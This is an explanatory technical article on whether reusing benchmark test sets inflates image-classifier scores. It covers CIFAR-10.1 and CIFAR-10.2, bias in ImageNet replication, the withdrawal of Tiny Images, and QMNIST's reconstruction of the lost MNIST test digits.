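In 2019, Recht and colleagues turned this idea into a simple mathematical model. Every image has a difficulty τ, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Every classifier has a skill s, and labels an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the share of the area under the standard normal curve that lies below x. Averaging over the images gives

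accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

Applying the inverse of Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, puts the accuracy on the probit scale. If the new images are harder on average than the old ones but have the same spread of difficulty, every classifier moves down that scale by the same distance. In percentage points, however, weaker classifiers lose more. The normal curve is high in the middle and low in the tails, so the same step lowers accuracy by many more points at 85% than at 98%.

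The five classifiers in the earlier table fit this model closely. Their drops range from 2.9 to 12.5 percentage points, but on the probit scale they all fall by between 0.42 and 0.45. Some others deviate more; DARC, for example, falls by 0.57. Still, a single increase in average difficulty reproduces most of the pattern, including the slope above 1. Adaptive overfitting gives no reason to expect such an even shift across methods from 2011 to 2018. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration and warn against treating it as the true explanation.

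The 325 replacement images in Barz and Denzler's ciFAIR-10 test set provide a separate hint that fresh selections from Tiny Images are harder. Their 110-layer ResNet mislabelled 526 images in the official test set and 577 in ciFAIR-10. Since the other images are the same in both sets, it must have mislabelled at least 51 of the replacements, or about 16%, give or take four points. A ResNet of the same depth mislabelled 14.8% of CIFAR-10.1 and 6.5% of the official test set. Different people selected the new images for ciFAIR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, but both selections came from the Tiny Images photographs that CIFAR-10 had not used.

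### Are the new images harder for people?

The researchers looked through the new photographs that no model had labelled correctly, and found that all were recognisable and had the right label. But they had chosen these photographs themselves, so they also asked nine graduate students from three research groups at Berkeley to label images from both test sets. The images appeared in random order, so the students didn't know which set each one came from.

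Recht and colleagues tested the students on only the hardest 5% or so of each set, ranked by how many models had mislabelled each image. This gave 500 old images and 115 new ones. The students' accuracy ranged from 67% to 85% on the old images and from 71% to 84% on the new ones. Four students did better on the old images and five on the new. On average, the students scored 0.8 points higher on the new images. Recht and colleagues took this as a sign that the new test set is not significantly harder for people, but called the study preliminary.

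With only 115 new images, each student's score on them is uncertain by roughly eight points either way. Averaging the nine students' scores only partly reduces this uncertainty, because they all labelled the same images and an unlucky selection would affect every score. The experiment could have detected a very large difference between the two groups of images, but not one of a few points.

The other problem is how the images were chosen, which a larger sample would not fix. Suppose 5% of the old images and 15% of the new ones are very hard. The hardest 5% of each set would then be equally hard, and the students would do equally well on both, even though the new set has three times the share of very hard images. The experiment therefore cannot measure how common such images are. The ranking also depends on the models' mistakes, which may differ from the mistakes people make. To compare how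 hard the two sets are for people, the students would have had to label random samples from each.

### The effect of the selection rule on ImageNet

None of the CIFAR-10.1 experiments changed the way people selected the images. Recht and colleagues did that with ImageNet, where they could measure how readily people accept a photograph as an example of a class. They collected candidate images from the photo-sharing site Flickr and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and picked those that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the image's selection frequency is the share of them who picked it.

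The researchers hid some of the original ImageNet images in the grids to measure their selection frequency in the same way, and it averaged 0.71. They then built three new test sets from the same candidates, differing only in the rule for choosing images. Each set had 10,000 images, ten for each of the 1,000 classes, and the researchers removed any wrongly labelled ones by hand.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
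|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Choose images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Choose the ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The changes are relative to accuracy on the original images. The average accuracy of the same models rises by about 14 points from the top row to the bottom, which is as large as the range between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few networks built to match it. The models did better on the set with the highest frequencies than on the original test images.

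This is the strongest evidence that a distribution gap can be large enough to explain such drops. The labels were correct in all three sets and the photographs came from the same source, yet changing how strictly people filtered them moved the scores by more than most models lost on CIFAR-10.1. Because the result comes from a different benchmark, it shows only that the mechanism is plausible for CIFAR-10.1. It also leaves unexplained why accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the first set, whose average selection frequency was slightly higher than that of the original images.

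### Bias from noisy agreement scores

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of that remaining drop to the matching itself. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would accept an image. When seven of ten workers pick a photograph from a pool of mostly poor candidates, that score probably overstates its quality. The same score is more likely to understate the quality of a photograph from ImageNet, where an earlier round of workers has already removed the poor images. Matching the two photographs by score therefore pairs a worse new image with a better old one.

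Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair ones that happen to land heads each time. Their records match those of the rigged coins perfectly, but they are still fair, and it would take another ten flips to show it.

They also worked out a simplified version of the problem, in which the true selection frequencies of the Flickr candidates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers α and β. The original images follow a similar curve shifted towards higher frequencies. With n workers per image, the matched set turns out to be a mixture. A fraction

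n / (n + α + β)

of it has the distribution of the original images, as intended, and the rest has the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. For α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the matched set is effectively unfiltered. With 40 workers the figure falls to 9%, and it never quite reaches zero.

To see how much this mattered, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge every image in the matched set and a sample of the original images. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were less recognisable, although they had scored slightly higher in the earlier measurement. Both figures are higher than before, probably because Engstrom and colleagues accepted only workers with a good record and made other changes to the task. But the workers could not tell which set an image came from, so these changes should have affected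 both sets about equally. The bias also appeared in the earlier data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated what the models would have scored if the true selection frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new images by their 40-worker scores reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because these scores are noisy, the researchers tried two ways to correct the remaining bias. The jackknife, a standard method that measures how an estimate changes when one observation is left out, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, with an uncertainty of 1.5.

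The correction also lowered the slope of the line relating new accuracy to old from 1.13 to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09. On ImageNet, there is therefore no longer clear evidence that a one-point gain on the old images brings a gain of more than one point on the new ones. A slope of 1 still gives no sign of diminishing returns, but it is weaker evidence against adaptive overfitting than a slope clearly above 1. The remaining 3.6-point drop could be due to overfitting, other differences between the images, or biases the correction does not cover. For example, some workers accept almost any image and others very few, and the statistical model does not account for these differences.

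Nobody can apply this correction to CIFAR-10.1 with the data that Recht and colleagues collected, because it requires knowing how many people judged each image in both sets and how many of them accepted it. The two people who selected CIFAR-10.1 did not record how close each decision was, and the Toronto labels don't distinguish clear examples from borderline ones either.

A similar bias may well still be present. The second selection started from a poorer pool than the first, because the Toronto students had already picked many of the suitable photographs. Even with identical standards, a person who sometimes misjudges images will accept a larger share of borderline ones from a poorer pool. This would make CIFAR-10.1 harder than the original test set, but the yes-or-no decisions are not enough to calculate by how much.

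## CIFAR-10.2, a second selection with its own training set

CIFAR-10.1 is a single selection of about 2,000 photographs, too few to train a network on. In 2020, Lu, Nott and colleagues published 12,000 more in *CIFAR 10.2*, 10,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. They again took the photographs from Tiny Images and closely followed the original procedure, but different people did the sorting.

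The paper that introduced the dataset, *Harder or Different?*, is named after two possible causes of a distribution gap. The new photographs may be harder, for instance because more of the objects are partly hidden. Or they may only be different, so that a network trained on the old photographs has learned patterns specific to the old selection that no longer help. A new training set can distinguish these two causes, which CIFAR-10.1 could not do very well.

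### How far scores fall

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested 1,060 models, from linear classifiers and nearest-neighbour methods to modern convolutional networks, on both new sets. They plotted new accuracy against old on the probit scale and fitted a line for each set. R², the share of variation in the new scores explained by the line, was 0.997 for CIFAR-10.2 and 0.995 for CIFAR-10.1. A model's score on the original test set therefore predicts its score on either new set almost perfectly.

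The slopes on this scale were 0.77 for CIFAR-10.2 and 0.85 for CIFAR-10.1. Slopes below 1 have a simpler explanation than adaptive overfitting, which would also make the line level off. Miller and colleagues included very weak models, and a model that guesses gets about 10% on any ten-class test set with equal classes. So the line has to start with no drop in accuracy at the bottom, and a drop among the better models brings its slope below 1.

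This also gives a rough way to turn the slopes into scores. If each line passes exactly through the guessing level, then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(0.10) + slope × ( Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(0.10) ).

For a model with 95% accuracy on the original test set, this gives about 89% on CIFAR-10.1 and 83% on CIFAR-10.2 (drops of roughly 6 and 12 points). The linear fit from Recht and colleagues gives a similar 88% for CIFAR-10.1. The CIFAR-10.2 figure is consistent with *Deephys* (Sarkar, Groth and colleagues, 2023), in which an 18-layer ResNet did about 10% worse on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10. There are still no diminishing returns in percentage points. By the same formula, an increase from 95% to 96% on the original test set corresponds to a gain of almost two points on CIFAR-10.2.

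A more recent comparison points the same way, though it measures something other than accuracy. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026), ten classifiers give each image a set of possible labels instead of a single one. A threshold chosen on the old data should make these sets contain the right label 80% of the time. They contained it only 66.2% of the time on CIFAR-10.1 and 63.9% on CIFAR-10.2. Both shortfalls are large, but the difference of about 2 points between the two test sets could be chance, since each has only 2,000 images.

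### Two drops from one old score

A model's drop on each new set includes the same original score. Write A for the amount by which test-set reuse inflated that score, and G₁ and G₂ for the accuracy lost to the distribution gaps of CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. Leaving out sampling error,

drop on CIFAR-10.1 = A + G₁,

drop on CIFAR-10.2 = A + G₂.

Subtracting one from the other removes A. If a model with 95% on the old images really loses about five points more on CIFAR-10.2, those five points cannot come from tuning on the old test set. Sampling error could account for about two of them. The rest must come from how people selected the photographs, so two careful selections from the same source can differ in difficulty by several points. CIFAR-10.2 is more direct evidence of this than the ImageNet experiments, which changed the selection rule on a different benchmark.

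The second drop doesn't help measure A, though. It is larger than the drop on CIFAR-10.1, so it puts a looser limit on A.

The second selection makes it much less likely that the drop on CIFAR-10.1 came from the taste of the two people who chose its images. It is less useful for explaining the drop, because both groups chose from photographs that CIFAR-10 had not used. If those photographs were poorer, both new sets would be harder for the same reason. Repeating the selection would also reproduce the kind of bias that Engstrom and colleagues found on ImageNet, rather than average it out.

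The size of CIFAR-10.2 may have made this worse. Lu and colleagues took six times as many images as Recht and colleagues from the same limited supply, so they may have had to accept more doubtful ones. That would explain why scores fall further on CIFAR-10.2, but slightly more lenient sorting would also explain it.

### Harder or different

Researchers can tell whether the new images are harder than the old ones or just different by training two networks of the same design, one on old images and one on new images, and testing both on both test sets. If the network trained on old images gets 85% on the old test set and 77% on the new one, either explanation fits, but the two explanations predict different results for the network trained on new images. The percentages in this table are invented.

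| Trained on | Only different: old test | Only different: new test | Only harder: old test | Only harder: new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old images | 85 | 77 | 85 | 77 |
| New images | 77 | 85 | 85 | 77 |

If the two selections differ but are equally hard, each network does better on the kind of image it was trained on, whereas both networks do worse on the new images if those are only harder.

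Real results could fall in between. Write g for the old-test accuracy minus the new-test accuracy of the network trained on old images, and g′ for the same difference for the network trained on new images. Then

part due to harder images = ( g + g′ ) / 2,

part due to different images = ( g − g′ ) / 2.

In the "only different" case, g is 8 and g′ is −8, so the parts are 0 and 8 points. In the "only harder" case, g and g′ are both 8, so the parts are 8 and 0. If the second network scored the same on both test sets, g′ would be 0 and each part would be 4 points. The split is still valid if the new photographs are also worse to learn from, as long as this lowers the second network's two scores by about the same amount.

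The comparison needs training sets of equal size, so the first network should learn from a random 10,000 of the 50,000 old training images. Using fewer images should not harm the comparison, because when Miller and colleagues trained networks on anything from 1% to 80% of the old training images, the scores were lower but stayed on the same line. Near-duplicates need more care, because if the two parts of CIFAR-10.2 share as many of them as the old training and test sets do, each network has an unfair advantage on its own test set. The sets would then look more different than they are.

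This is a much stronger test than the attempt by Recht and colleagues to add about 1,000 new images to the 50,000 old ones, because one of the networks learns from new images alone. But it cannot show whether the new images are harder or the old score is inflated. If researchers had chosen a design because it happened to suit the 10,000 old test images, that design might keep some of its advantage on those images even after training on CIFAR-10.2, and the new images would look harder than they are. The cross-validation results indicate that any such advantage is small.

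### Networks trained on neither set

Miller and colleagues studied the same question with networks that had learned from neither selection. They tested ImageNet-trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 images without further training, which researchers call zero-shot use. ImageNet has more than 100 classes for dogs alone, so they listed by hand which ImageNet classes belong to each CIFAR-10 class. They enlarged each image and took the listed class with the highest score as the network's answer.

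Nothing in such a network's training favors the old selection. If the new images were different but no harder, it should do equally well on both test sets. If they were only harder, it should lose about as much accuracy as a CIFAR-trained network with the same score on the old images. The ImageNet networks did lose accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, but less than CIFAR-trained networks of similar accuracy. Miller and colleagues conclude that the drop comes partly from training on the old selection and partly from harder images. They add that this agrees with the earlier work of Lu and colleagues, but they do not give accuracies for the four combinations of training and test set, so the agreement does not show how large each effect is.

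Overfitting to the CIFAR-10 test set can explain little of the remaining loss. These networks had learned from ImageNet, and nobody had chosen the trained versions for their CIFAR-10 test scores, so reuse of that test set can have done little to raise those scores. Yet they did worse on the new photographs too.

When Miller and colleagues trained the ImageNet networks further on CIFAR-10, the networks became more accurate on both test sets, but their accuracies on the two sets again fell along the same line as those of networks trained only on CIFAR-10. The smaller drop in accuracy therefore seems to depend on keeping CIFAR-10 out of the final training, and not simply on having seen more pictures.

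Sarkar and colleagues compared a network's responses to the old and new sets, using a tool that shows which images most strongly activate each of the network's units. The units responded to nearly the same classes in both sets, and few responded less strongly to the new images. But among the images that the network confused, such as planes and dogs, they found many difficult or wrongly labelled ones in CIFAR-10.2. A wrong label counts against an accurate network whatever it was trained on, so it would appear in the table as a harder image. Sarkar and colleagues did not count the wrong labels, so we can't tell from their examples how much of the drop these labels explain.

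### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

A third selection from Tiny Images is no longer realistic, because Torralba, Fergus and Freeman took the collection offline at the end of June 2020. It contained racist and sexist labels. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that nearly 2,000 images were labelled with a racial slur, and that the collection also included pornographic photographs taken without the subjects' consent. Science Foundation Ireland, in *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020), attributes the withdrawal to research by Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student in Dublin. According to The Next Web (2020), MIT acted after the news site The Register alerted it.

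The offensive labels came from WordNet, whose nouns include slurs and were used as the search terms. In a public letter, the Tiny Images team explained that there were too many images to check by hand and that, at 32 by 32 pixels, they were often too small for people to recognise. The team therefore decided not to release a cleaned version, as Gizmodo reports, and asked other researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies.

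Anyone who respects that request cannot repeat the selection a third time, or ask several people to judge the leftover photographs to find out how much poorer that pool was than the one the Toronto students started with. Researchers can still collect photographs of the same ten classes elsewhere, but a new source adds another difference. CINIC-10, for example, has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but includes many photographs from ImageNet. On those photographs, Miller and colleagues found a probit slope of 0.62. By the rough formula above, a model with 95% on CIFAR-10 would score only about 70% on them. A drop of 25 points would make it impossible to detect an inflation of one or two points in the old score.

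### How a fresh test set stops being fresh

A different problem with the two existing sets is that they are public. A test set is fresh only for models that people designed and chose without using it. CIFAR-10.1 will always be fresh for a network published in 2015, so the results for the older models stand. For a network designed after CIFAR-10.1 was released in 2018, we can't tell whether the set is fresh without knowing how the network's designers used it.

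Researchers soon began to use CIFAR-10.1 like any other benchmark. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2019) compares network designs, several of them found by automatic search, on both the original test set and CIFAR-10.1. Accuracy was 3% to 7% lower on CIFAR-10.1, and the paper's own design came first on both sets. A single comparison does no harm if the designs were already final, but later researchers can use the published scores to choose which designs to build on. The original test set lost its independence in the same way.

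By 2021, Miller and colleagues alone had run 5,315 evaluations on CIFAR-10.1 and 11,212 on CIFAR-10.2, counting networks saved partway through training. This was not tuning, because they were studying the relation between scores rather than trying to pick the best model. Others now use the sets to develop methods for data that differ from the training data. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) includes both among the test sets for a method that estimates a model's accuracy without labels. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) uses CIFAR-10.1 to try out a statistical test for detecting new kinds of data, and *Symmetry-Aware Convex Shrinkage for High-Dimensional Covariance Estimation* (2026) uses it to check whether a statistical estimate still holds on shifted data. If people keep the versions of such methods that work best on these images, the images are no longer an independent check on those methods.

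Reusing a test set to choose between models also inflates scores more when the set is small. If someone keeps the highest-scoring of 100 versions of a network, all exactly 90% accurate and with independent mistakes, its score will be about 0.75 points too high on 10,000 images and about 1.7 points too high on 2,000.

Another doubt is that models trained on very large collections of web images may have seen the test photographs during training. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Tiny Images also came from web searches, so CLIP may have seen full-size originals of photographs in all three test sets. Miller and colleagues discuss a clearer case, a network trained on CIFAR-10 and additional Tiny Images photographs without human labels, which they note may have included images from CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. If so, those images helped little, since the network's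 scores fell exactly on the line for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

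## QMNIST, the MNIST test digits that were never released

MNIST's makers had already chosen the 50,000 lost test digits by the summer of 1994, so the digits did not have to be selected again, unlike the new CIFAR-10 photographs. The original scans are still in NIST's handwriting collection, but the program that turned them into MNIST images had disappeared. A careless replacement for that program could make the recovered digits harder or easier than the published ones, which would bring back the distribution gap.

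### From NIST's forms to MNIST

NIST gathered the handwriting on printed forms. *Machine-Assisted Human Classification of Segmented Characters for OCR Testing and Training* (Wilkinson, Garris and Geist, 1992) describes how the institute prepared it for a conference on programs that read handwriting. Software cut the scanned forms into single characters. The training collection came from 2,100 forms filled in by Census Bureau employees. The software cut 11.2% of these characters wrongly, so one laboratory worker spent about six months confirming, correcting or rejecting each image.

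The test collection came from 500 forms filled out by high-school students, and NIST needed it sooner. A recognition program proposed a label for each character and was right about 90% of the time. Several people then checked the proposed labels on screens of up to 1,024 images that had all been given the same label. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that such a screen influences the person checking it. Someone who would read an ambiguous character as a nine if it appeared alone may accept it as a four when it appears among a thousand fours.

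They did not measure how often this happened, so some of the students' digits may have debatable labels. That matters because the best method in the public table misreads only 23 digits. But the released and unreleased student digits went through the same check, so debatable labels should be about equally common in both.

*Comparison of classifier methods* (Bottou, Cortes and colleagues, 1994) describes in two paragraphs how the two collections were turned into MNIST. The makers sorted the students' digits by writer and put those of 250 students in the new training set and those of the other 250 in the new test set, which gave each set nearly 30,000 digits. They then filled both sets up to 60,000 with the employees' digits, starting at number 0 for training and at number 35,000 for testing. NIST had stored these digits writer by writer, and the training set used them only up to number 30,949,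 so the gap of 4,050 unused digits kept any employee from appearing in both sets.

Finally, the makers shrank each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box and centred it in a 28 by 28 frame by its centre of mass (the average position of the ink). LeCun and colleagues mention an earlier version by Burges and Cortes, who centred each digit by its outer edges. Some methods, including nearest neighbours, make fewer errors with that centring. The position of a digit in its frame can therefore affect a score even when the handwriting is the same.

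### What the recipe left out

When Yadav and Bottou applied the rules for selecting digits to the NIST collection, they got a training set that almost matched MNIST's, with one zero too many and one eight too few. The written rules also give the number of student digits as 58,527, but the collection contains 58,646. Yadav and Bottou concluded that the written number was a mistake, because leaving out 119 digits would probably have changed the counts by more than one zero and one eight.

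The image processing was much harder to repeat. NIST's scans are 128 by 128 pixels, each either black or white. The 1994 paper gives no details of how the makers cropped the scans, which stray specks they ignored, or how they fitted a tall, narrow digit into a square. It also doesn't explain how they shrank that square or rounded the centre of mass to a whole pixel.

An approximate imitation of MNIST is good enough for many purposes, but it is a poor test for overfitting. *EMNIST* (2017) converted NIST's letters and digits to the MNIST format but shrank them differently, filling as much of the frame as possible inside a two-pixel border. An EMNIST digit can therefore be 24 pixels tall, compared with 20 in MNIST. If an MNIST classifier did worse on these digits, their size could be the cause, so the result would be weak evidence of overfitting.

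Tracing each MNIST digit to its source required much more precision. Many 1s look nearly alike after shrinking and are best told apart by the grey pixels along their edges. Suppose a scanned digit is 100 pixels tall. Each pixel of the 20-pixel version then covers a block of 5 by 5 scanned pixels. If 10 of those 25 pixels are ink, the new pixel gets 40% of the maximum value of 255, which is 102. Moving the crop by one scanned pixel changes the amount of ink in this block and in most others along the digit's outline. The grey values are therefore almost unique to each digit, but they identify its source only if the crop and the shrinking method are right.

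### Matching the digits to their sources

Bottou had joined the 1994 comparison only after MNIST was finished, but he and Yadav knew of an image-resizing routine in an old part of Lush, a programming environment that grew out of neural-network software from the 1980s and 1990s. Most programs resize images by interpolation, estimating each new pixel from a few nearby old ones. The Lush routine instead calculates exactly how much of each old pixel lies under each new one.

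Yadav and Bottou used this routine and the published recipe to build a first version that behaved very much like MNIST in machine-learning experiments, but they could not reliably match its digits to the MNIST originals. Producing similar error rates was evidently a much weaker test of the reconstruction than reproducing the same pixels.

They looked for digits that were easy to recognise in both sets. For example, the lightest zero in their training set was also the lightest zero in MNIST's. They adjusted the centring and resampling until the grey pixels of such pairs agreed, which gave them a second version.

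This version was close enough for automatic matching. Yadav and Bottou measured the L2 distance between rebuilt and original digits, allowing for small shifts, and found that the smallest distance reliably indicated a true match. They then ran the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the members of two lists one to one so that the total distance is as small as possible. Without the one-to-one rule, several similar rebuilt digits could all be paired with the same MNIST digit.

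Most of the 60,000 training digits had a good match. The worst pairs showed where the new program still treated a scan differently from the old one. Yadav and Bottou inspected these pairs, corrected the cropping and ran the matching again. They also found that the extra zero in their training set was a duplicate that the MNIST makers had noticed and removed. Removing it would have made room for one more digit at the end of the set, which probably explains the missing eight.

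The old Lush routine has a defect, a factor of 0.99 that produces faint, regular patterns in the dark parts of thick strokes, and MNIST images have the same patterns. Their spacing depends on the size of the image that enters the routine. From the spacing, Yadav and Bottou worked out that MNIST's makers had enlarged small digits to 20 by 20 pixels by first doubling the resolution and then shrinking the result.

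Yadav and Bottou called the work "surprisingly addictive" and stopped at the fifth version. They named the dataset Quasi-MNIST, or QMNIST for short.

They had tuned the program only on training images, so the 10,000 published test digits could serve as an independent check. The digits picked by the selection rules had also matched the training images almost one for one. No list of the 50,000 lost test digits survives, so this match is the main reason to trust that the same rules pick out the right ones.

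### How close the copies are

An MNIST image consists of 784 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 255. The median L2 distance between a training digit and its reconstruction is 8.7, whereas changing one pixel from white to black would give a distance of 255. About 76 pixels, each off by a single grey level, would produce a distance of 8.7. Yadav and Bottou found that half of the distances lie between 7.1 and 10.5, and that the largest is 17.3. In a typical image no pixel is off by more than one level, and in the worst image none is off by more than three.

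These figures leave aside 147 of the 60,000 training digits, about 0.25%, that are one pixel away from their position in MNIST. These shifts happen because the centre of mass is rounded. When it lies very close to the boundary between two pixels, a tiny difference in the greys can change which way it rounds and move the entire digit. Yadav and Bottou reversed the shifts before calculating the distances.

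MNIST has substantially more pixels with a value of exactly 128 than QMNIST and fewer with a value of 255, a difference that remains unexplained. The QMNIST program stretches the values in each image to fill the range from 0 to 255 and rounds them to whole numbers. Yadav and Bottou could not think of a rule simple enough to be plausible that would produce MNIST's counts.

Since no pixel is off by more than three levels, the surplus pixels at 128 must have values between 125 and 131 in QMNIST. Most classifiers should barely react to differences this small. A possible exception is a support vector machine with a very narrow kernel, which treats even slightly different images as dissimilar. Yadav and Bottou tested one whose scores on the published and recovered digits did not fit the pattern of the other classifiers. The machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf suggested that it might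 be reacting to these differences.

### The same test digits in both versions

Yadav and Bottou also rebuilt the 10,000 published test digits, so they could check whether the remaining differences affect scores. This set, QMNIST10K, contains the same handwriting as the official test set, so sampling error cancels out when the two are compared. If years of tuning have favoured these particular digits, scores on both versions should be inflated about equally. Any difference in score must therefore come from the reconstruction.

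They first tested LeNet-5, a convolutional network from the 1990s, using a variant preserved in Lush. After training on MNIST, the network misread 82 of the official test digits (0.82%) and 81 of their reconstructions (0.81%). It gave both versions the same label for every digit but one, where its two highest-scoring classes were almost tied.

Yadav and Bottou repeated the comparison with other classifiers and also trained each one on the rebuilt training digits. The table gives error rates in per cent. The nearest-neighbour method labels a digit by a vote among the three most similar training digits.

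| Classifier | Trained on MNIST: official test set | Trained on MNIST: QMNIST10K | Trained on QMNIST: official test set | Trained on QMNIST: QMNIST10K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.95 |
| Network with 800 hidden units | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
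| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Replacing the official test digits with their reconstructions never changes an error rate by more than 0.01 percentage points, or one digit in 10,000. Four other models, which Yadav and Bottou took from a public MNIST challenge, gave the same result. Replacing the training digits changes the error rate by at most 0.02 points, and for the networks some of that may be normal variation between training runs.

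LeNet-5 misclassifies 1.08% of the 50,000 recovered digits. Given the control result, imperfect reconstruction is very unlikely to explain more than a small part of the increase from 0.82%. Nobody can compare the recovered digits with the original MNIST versions, which no longer exist. But the scans come from the same two collections, and the program worked on 10,000 test digits that weren't used to tune it, so it should work about equally well on the rest.

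### What the tracing revealed about MNIST

The reconstruction revealed a rounding error in MNIST. The makers meant to put each digit's centre of mass in the middle of the frame, but the error left it half a pixel away on average. Yadav and Bottou report that networks and other classifiers trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the official test set.

Someone who rebuilt the lost digits exactly as the recipe describes would have centred them correctly. Classifiers trained on MNIST would then probably have made more errors on them, and the increase would have looked like the result of overfitting. The half-pixel difference therefore matters to anyone who wants to measure overfitting with these digits, although a referee of Yadav and Bottou's paper wondered whether readers should care about such fine-grained details.

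Duplicates are much less of a concern than in CIFAR-10. The whole NIST collection contains exactly three duplicate digits. Only one of them, a zero, was in the parts used for MNIST, and MNIST's makers removed it.

The order of the training digits can cause a less obvious problem. The first 58,100 images alternate between students' digits, in random order, and employees' digits, in their original sequence, one writer after another. Networks usually learn from small batches of images. If the batches follow the order of the file, about half of each batch is likely to come from a single writer, so Yadav and Bottou recommend shuffling the images first.

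The tracing also shows that the students' digits come first in the MNIST test set and the employees' digits follow, so anyone who tested on only the first 5,000 used the harder half. LeCun and colleagues state the opposite order on the MNIST web page, where they describe the first 5,000 as the cleaner digits from NIST's original training collection.

QMNIST's labels record who wrote each digit and where it appears in the NIST collection. The first MNIST training digit, for example, is number 229,421. Since the published digits match their reconstructions one to one, this information also applies to MNIST. The referee suggested using it for cross-validation that leaves out specific writers, which would test how well a classifier reads digits by people whose writing was not in its training data. The labels also show that the 10,000 published test digits and the 50,000 recovered ones come from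 different mixes of writers.

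## Scores on the recovered digits and how well the two sets match

Yadav and Bottou published exact error rates for ten classifiers trained on the MNIST training digits, measured on both the 10,000 published test digits and the 50,000 recovered ones, which they call QMNIST50K. All ten had higher error rates on the recovered digits, by 0.08 to 0.41 percentage points. These increases are small compared with the accuracy drops on CIFAR-10.1, which ranged from about 3 to 15 points.

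### Error rates, rankings and settings

| Classifier | Error on MNIST (%) | Error on QMNIST50K (%) | Difference (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 3.19 | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.61 | 2.02 | 0.41 | 2.9 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| Challenge network B | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
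| Challenge network D | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| Challenge network C | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 2.3 |
| Challenge ensemble | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 1.5 |

The multilayer perceptron is a plain neural network with one layer of 800 hidden units between the pixels and the ten possible answers. The ensemble, the best of the four public challenge models, combines three convolutional networks. The z column shows each difference relative to what chance would produce, using the formula below.

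The increases look larger as proportions. LeNet-5 and the ensemble both made about a third more errors per digit on the recovered set. LeNet-5 dates from the 1990s, whereas adaptive overfitting should have inflated the newest scores most. Nearest neighbours has little to tune and had the smallest proportional increase, 8%, as adaptive overfitting would predict. VGG-11 had the largest, 43%, but it misclassified only 37 published digits, so its true increase could be anything from almost nothing to a doubling. The uncertainty is too large to tell whether newer or more heavily tuned methods had larger proportional increases.

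The classifiers rank in almost the same order on both sets. Only two pairs of neighbours change places, VGG-11 with ResNet-18 and LeNet-5 with challenge network B. In each pair, one classifier got just four more of the published digits right than the other.

Yadav and Bottou also checked whether tuning on the published digits leads to good settings. For nearest neighbours, they varied the number of neighbours from one to nine, and three was best on both sets. For the support vector machine, they varied the penalty for training mistakes and the width of the kernel, the function that measures how alike two images are. The same values were best on both sets.

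The exception was the size of the perceptron's hidden layer. Averaged over five training runs, 700 units gave the lowest error on the published digits and 1,100 on the recovered ones. Choosing 700 units based on the MNIST score would have raised the error on the recovered digits very little, because all sizes from 300 to 1,100 performed very similarly. A paired comparison on the published digits showed no significant difference among them. When Yadav and Bottou trained the perceptrons on the reconstructed training digits instead, the best size for the recovered test digits was 900, barely ahead of 1,100.

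### Could chance explain the difference?

A two-sample test of error rates compares the difference between two scores with its expected chance variation. Write e₁ for the error rate on the n₁ = 10,000 published digits and e₂ for the rate on the n₂ = 50,000 recovered ones. Then

z = ( e₂ − e₁ ) / √( e₁ × (1 − e₁) / n₁ + e₂ × (1 − e₂) / n₂ ).

For LeNet-5, the difference is 0.26 points and the square root is about 0.10 points, so z is about 2.6. If both sets were independent random samples from one distribution and nobody had tuned on either, z would fall outside ±2 about 5% of the time and outside ±2.6 about 1% of the time. Four of the ten classifiers have a z above 2. A common variant of the test, which uses the combined error rate of both sets in the square root, gives slightly lower values (2.3 for LeNet-5), but the same four stay above 2.

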